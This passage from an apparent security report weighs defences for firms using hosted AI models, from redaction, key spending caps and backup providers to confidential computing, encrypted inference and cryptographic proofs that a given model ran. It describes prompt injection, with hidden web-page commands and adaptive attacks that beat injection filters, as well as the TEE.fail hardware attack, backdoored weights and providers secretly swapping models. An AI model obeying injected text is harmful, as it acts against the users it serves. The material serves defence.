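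Britain's rules for what it calls critical third parties are similar and took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers they cover, based on whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Named suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the Bank of England and the two financial regulators. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not named any companies, according to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In January 2026 the committee urged it to name the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on.

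Both regimes apply only to suppliers of financial firms. If every law firm or hospital in a country rented the same model, its provider would not count as critical under either regime. An inference host such as Fireworks AI could also have thousands of customers across many industries without being important enough to any one industry for that industry's regulator to act.

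## Which protections work, and who can put them in place?

These financial rules do not cover most firms, which have to arrange their own protection. A customer acting alone can limit what a thief gets and how much money it loses to a stolen key. But unless it runs the model itself, it needs the provider's help to keep the provider from reading its requests or to get proof of which model answered.

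### Sending less data

A company can protect some data by not sending it. In the Cursor theft, the stolen folder held no coding sessions from users who had turned on Privacy Mode. An app can also send a model three matching pages instead of twenty, though the model may then miss a fact on a page it didn't receive. The app's maker can also avoid making extra copies for usage statistics, like the copies Notion lost.

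If the model needs a document but not the names in it, the company can redact the document first. A program on the company's own computer finds names, account numbers and passwords, replaces each with a placeholder such as "Person 1", and keeps a list of the originals. The program then restores the originals in the model's answer. Redaction could have stopped the Cursor attack from spreading if it had removed the credentials from the saved sessions.

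Many API keys begin with a fixed series of characters, so a simple pattern search can find them. Names are harder to find because a redaction program has to identify them from context. It will miss some and will also remove ordinary words that the model needed, such as the month "May". Even a low miss rate matters in a document with many names. Suppose a program finds 98% of names (an invented figure) and a contract mentions 20 people. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such contracts would still contain at least one name.

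Removing every name may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred people's location and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. Sending embeddings instead of text doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have turned embeddings back into text close to the original.

Some schemes go further and replace sensitive words at random, with a mathematical limit on what the replacement reveals. For any two words w and w′ and any replacement y, the scheme ensures that

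P(y replaces w) ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × P(y replaces w′)

Here d is the distance in meaning between the two words, and ε sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the distance between "diabetes" and "asthma" is 1. If ε is 1, no replacement can be more than 2.7 times as likely for one illness as for the other, so a reader who sees the replacement learns little about the original. If ε is 5, the limit is 148 times, which is very weak protection. But a small ε makes the text less useful to the model. One scheme, InferDPT, uses a model on the customer's side to repair the answer.

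Zhou and colleagues conclude that such schemes protect explicit identifiers better than the meaning of a request. If the program removes both companies' names from a lawyer's question about a planned takeover, a reader can still tell that the question is about a takeover.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A customer can limit what each key may do, how long it works and how much it can spend. The most a thief can cost the customer is roughly

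loss = the smaller of (spending cap) and (spending per hour × hours until the key stops working)

A stolen key that expires in 12 hours could cost the victim $50,000 at a rate of $100,000 a day, which Google and Mandiant saw victims exceed. With a spending cap of $500 a day, it could cost at most $1,000, and only if those 12 hours ran past midnight, when the cap resets.

Expiry dates would probably have helped in the two thefts that Wiz traced. Heavy use began four days after one theft and seven days after the other, by which time one-day keys would have expired, although a thief who knew this might have used them at once. Short-lived keys also help less if the platform stores the master credential that issues new ones, because an intruder can steal that instead. Restricting what a key can do is not always enough, since thieves made more than a million successful calls with the more tightly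 restricted of the two keys.

A spending cap has to stop requests, since an alert alone leaves the key working until somebody reads it. But a cap can also cut off the company's own users on a busy day, and an attacker could use up the allowance to shut the product down. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed targets attacks on cost or availability, so the argument for caps is based on calculations like these rather than on trials.

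An easier measure is to delete unused access. In the Qubole thefts, this would have removed most of the attacker's ways in without interrupting any work.

Companies need the right logs to watch for misuse. Amazon's standard management log recorded when the attacker took on a customer's role and listed its storage folders, but not which files were downloaded. Morrow and colleagues advise companies to turn on logging of individual file reads for sensitive storage. The attacker also used TruffleHog, a program that searches for passwords and keys and tests whether they work. A company can run it on its own files first.

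### Limiting what injected text can do

Customers can also protect themselves against prompt injection, but many filters fail when an attacker adapts to them. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which attacks got past all eight injection defences tested, succeeding more than half the time against each. In another study, attacks beat twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. These filters usually rely on a language model to recognise malicious instructions, and an attacker can deceive that model too.

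A stronger approach limits what the application can do after it reads an outsider's text. In CaMeL, one such system, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads web pages and emails but can't choose any tools. A hidden command on a web page therefore can't add a payment to the program, though the page can still supply false information. But CaMeL can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text, such as "do whatever this email asks".

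### A second provider

Suppose a firm keeps a second provider as a backup, and each of the two is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down

0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time

or about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's outages come from a cause they share, both are down

0.05% + (0.45% × 0.45%) ≈ 0.052% of the time

or about 4.6 hours a year. That is still much better than 44 hours, but nearly all of it now comes from the shared cause, so a third provider with the same dependency would hardly help.

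The drawback of adding a second provider is that another company may hold the firm's data. If each provider has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and their breaches are independent, the chance that at least one suffers a breach is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, roughly double the risk with one provider. The amount of data exposed depends on how the firm divides its requests. A breach at one provider exposes half as much as before if each gets half the requests, and just as much as before if both get all of them. A backup that gets requests only during outages would hold about 0.5% of them.

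An untested backup provider may not work when needed, because prompts written for one model can fail on another. The firm can test the backup in advance with made-up data, so that the test exposes no real records. Having a backup also means the firm must protect a second set of keys.

### Confidential computing

Providers can reduce several risks by separating customers' caches, padding encrypted messages and deleting logs sooner. To keep the machine's operator from reading requests while the model processes them, they can use confidential computing, which relies on special hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system in which Intel and Nvidia processors keep prompts, answers and model weights encrypted outside the chips, with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. A customer can check the machine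 before sending anything, through a process called attestation:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The graphics processor produces a signed report of its own.
3. The customer's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts.
4. If they match, it sends the prompt over a connection that only the verified machine can decrypt.

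This protects live requests from a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. It wouldn't have protected the files stolen from Fireworks customers, because those were stored copies. The customer also needs to know what the verified program does with a prompt, since a program that copies every prompt to an ordinary log could pass the check. Apple's Private Cloud Compute addresses this by publishing its software images and keeping nothing after it answers. Google Cloud also supports confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 processors, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes.

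Confidential computing can now run with little loss of speed. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that H100s in confidential mode processed text 4 to 8% more slowly, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with standard software.

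Encryption slows communication with the graphics processor but hardly affects its calculations. Each command took about 12 millionths of a second longer to send. In a test that imitated a language model, a step that needed 181 separate commands took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not test whether the protection withstands attacks.

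In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on this kind of hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, sometimes including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even when the customer checks for Nvidia's protection. SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access, so an intruder can't carry it out over the internet. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

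Customers who use confidential computing still have to trust whoever can open the server. They may also remain exposed to other customers. Zhou and colleagues reviewed no study that tested whether response times still leak information from a protected machine with a shared prompt cache.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server never decrypts the prompt, so the customer doesn't need to trust its hardware to keep the text secret. The customer encrypts the input with a key that stays on its own computer. The server calculates on the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result:

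decrypt(encrypt(a) + encrypt(b)) ≈ a + b

decrypt(encrypt(a) × encrypt(b)) ≈ a × b

Language models also need operations such as division and exponentials, which the server must approximate with long series of additions and multiplications. The server can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before refreshing it, and refreshing is slow.

Without encryption, Llama 3 8B can process a 128-token prompt in well under a second. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), this took 366.4 seconds on one H100 in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reduced the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, though using eight took about twice as much total processor time. These times cover only the first pass over the prompt, after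 which the model must write its answer one token at a time.

Several companies can instead share the work so that no single one sees the whole input. One such system, PUMA, took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It protects the input only if its three parties follow the rules and don't pool what they know.

Encryption alone doesn't show that the provider ran the right model. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the agreed procedure but may try to learn what the prompt says. The server can still see the prompt's length.

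### Proving that a given model ran

Statistical tests can show that a service's answers differ from those of the promised model. A cryptographic proof can instead show that one particular answer came from one particular model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights W, a kind of fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer y, it supplies a proof that

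y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's calculation, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

Such proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds for each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Other systems are faster, including FlashProve and Sable, both from 2026:

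| System | Model | What it proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the zkLLM time. It also proposes a method that records the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but the method relies on an assumption about how models' internal numbers differ rather than on cryptographic assumptions.

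In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the model's weights, so a company could use it for a closed model. Sable doesn't hide them, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for open-weight models.

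A customer could lower the cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers. If a provider replaces the model in 10% of requests and the customer picks 50 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one replacement is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At Sable's price, 50 proofs would cost $3.20. The customer has to choose the answers after receiving them, or the provider could use the correct model only for those it expected to prove.

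Even with faster proofs, a provider using Sable or FlashProve would have to serve its customers a version of its model that uses exact whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary services use approximate arithmetic, whose results vary slightly from one machine to another. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

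Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by checking random parts of the ordinary service's calculation, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Song, an independent researcher, took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

For open-weight models, the customer can do some of the checking itself. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication without repeating it, called Freivalds' algorithm. The customer picks a secret list of random numbers r and calculates W × r once, in advance. When the server claims that x × W = y, the customer checks whether

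y × r = x × (W × r)

As a small example, let x be (4, 5), let the rows of W be (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let r be (1, 2). Then W × r is (4, 6), and the right-hand side is 4 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 46. The correct answer, y = (8, 19), gives 8 + 2 × 19 = 46. If the server returns (9, 19), the result is 47 instead of 46, so the customer knows the server's answer is wrong.

*Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data, including precomputed values for such checks, to verify a version of Llama 4 whose weights take about 400 gigabytes. The server does no work beyond running the model, but the provider still has to take part because an ordinary interface returns only the finished text.

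### Who can use the 50 defences

Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 20 protect against a dishonest or curious provider, and customers can use six of these without the provider's help. Five alter the prompt before the customer sends it, and the sixth is Gao and colleagues' statistical test of a model's identity. Ten of the others use cryptography or special hardware, so the provider has to run the encrypted calculation, produce the proof or let customers check its hardware. The review covers work up to June 2026, so it leaves out Sable and the newest encrypted systems, which also need the provider's cooperation.

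Researchers also test defences on live services much less often than they test attacks. Of the 70 studies of attacks or measurements, 45 (64%) included a live service, compared with 15 of the 50 defences (30%). The gap comes from defences that only a provider can install. Researchers had tested three of these 30 (10%) on a live service, compared with 12 of the 20 that customers can install (60%). Anyone with an account can try an attack, but an outside researcher can't change a provider's servers to try a defence. Providers may have run unpublished tests of their own.

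### Running an open-weight model oneself

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids many of these problems. Its prompts don't reach a model provider, so they can't leak from the provider's logs, and a court can't order the provider to keep them. The firm can check the model file's fingerprint and keep using that version as long as it likes. It also shares no cache with outside customers, and nobody bills it for hidden tokens.

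If the firm rents the machines from a cloud company, that company could still read the data. In that case, the firm can choose confidential computing for itself, provided the cloud company offers suitable machines.

Other risks remain. Prompt injection still works, any backdoor in the downloaded weights is still there, and the model makes the same mistakes as every other copy. The firm may also keep its own logs, which an intruder could steal.

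The firm also takes over work that the provider used to do. It has to repair flaws in the serving software, such as the ones that developers copied from Llama Stack into other programs. Attackers look for poorly protected AI servers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited the LiteLLM gateway, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. An intruder can't run up an unlimited bill on hardware that the firm owns, but can use up the capacity that staff need. If the machines fail, the firm needs spare hardware or a rented backup, and using a rented backup means sending data out again.

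Whether the firm ends up safer depends partly on how well it can protect the new server. In the earlier illustration, four outside companies, each with a 2% chance of a breach a year, gave a combined 7.8% chance of at least one breach. Replacing all four with the firm's own server lowers that chance only if the server's yearly risk is below 7.8%.
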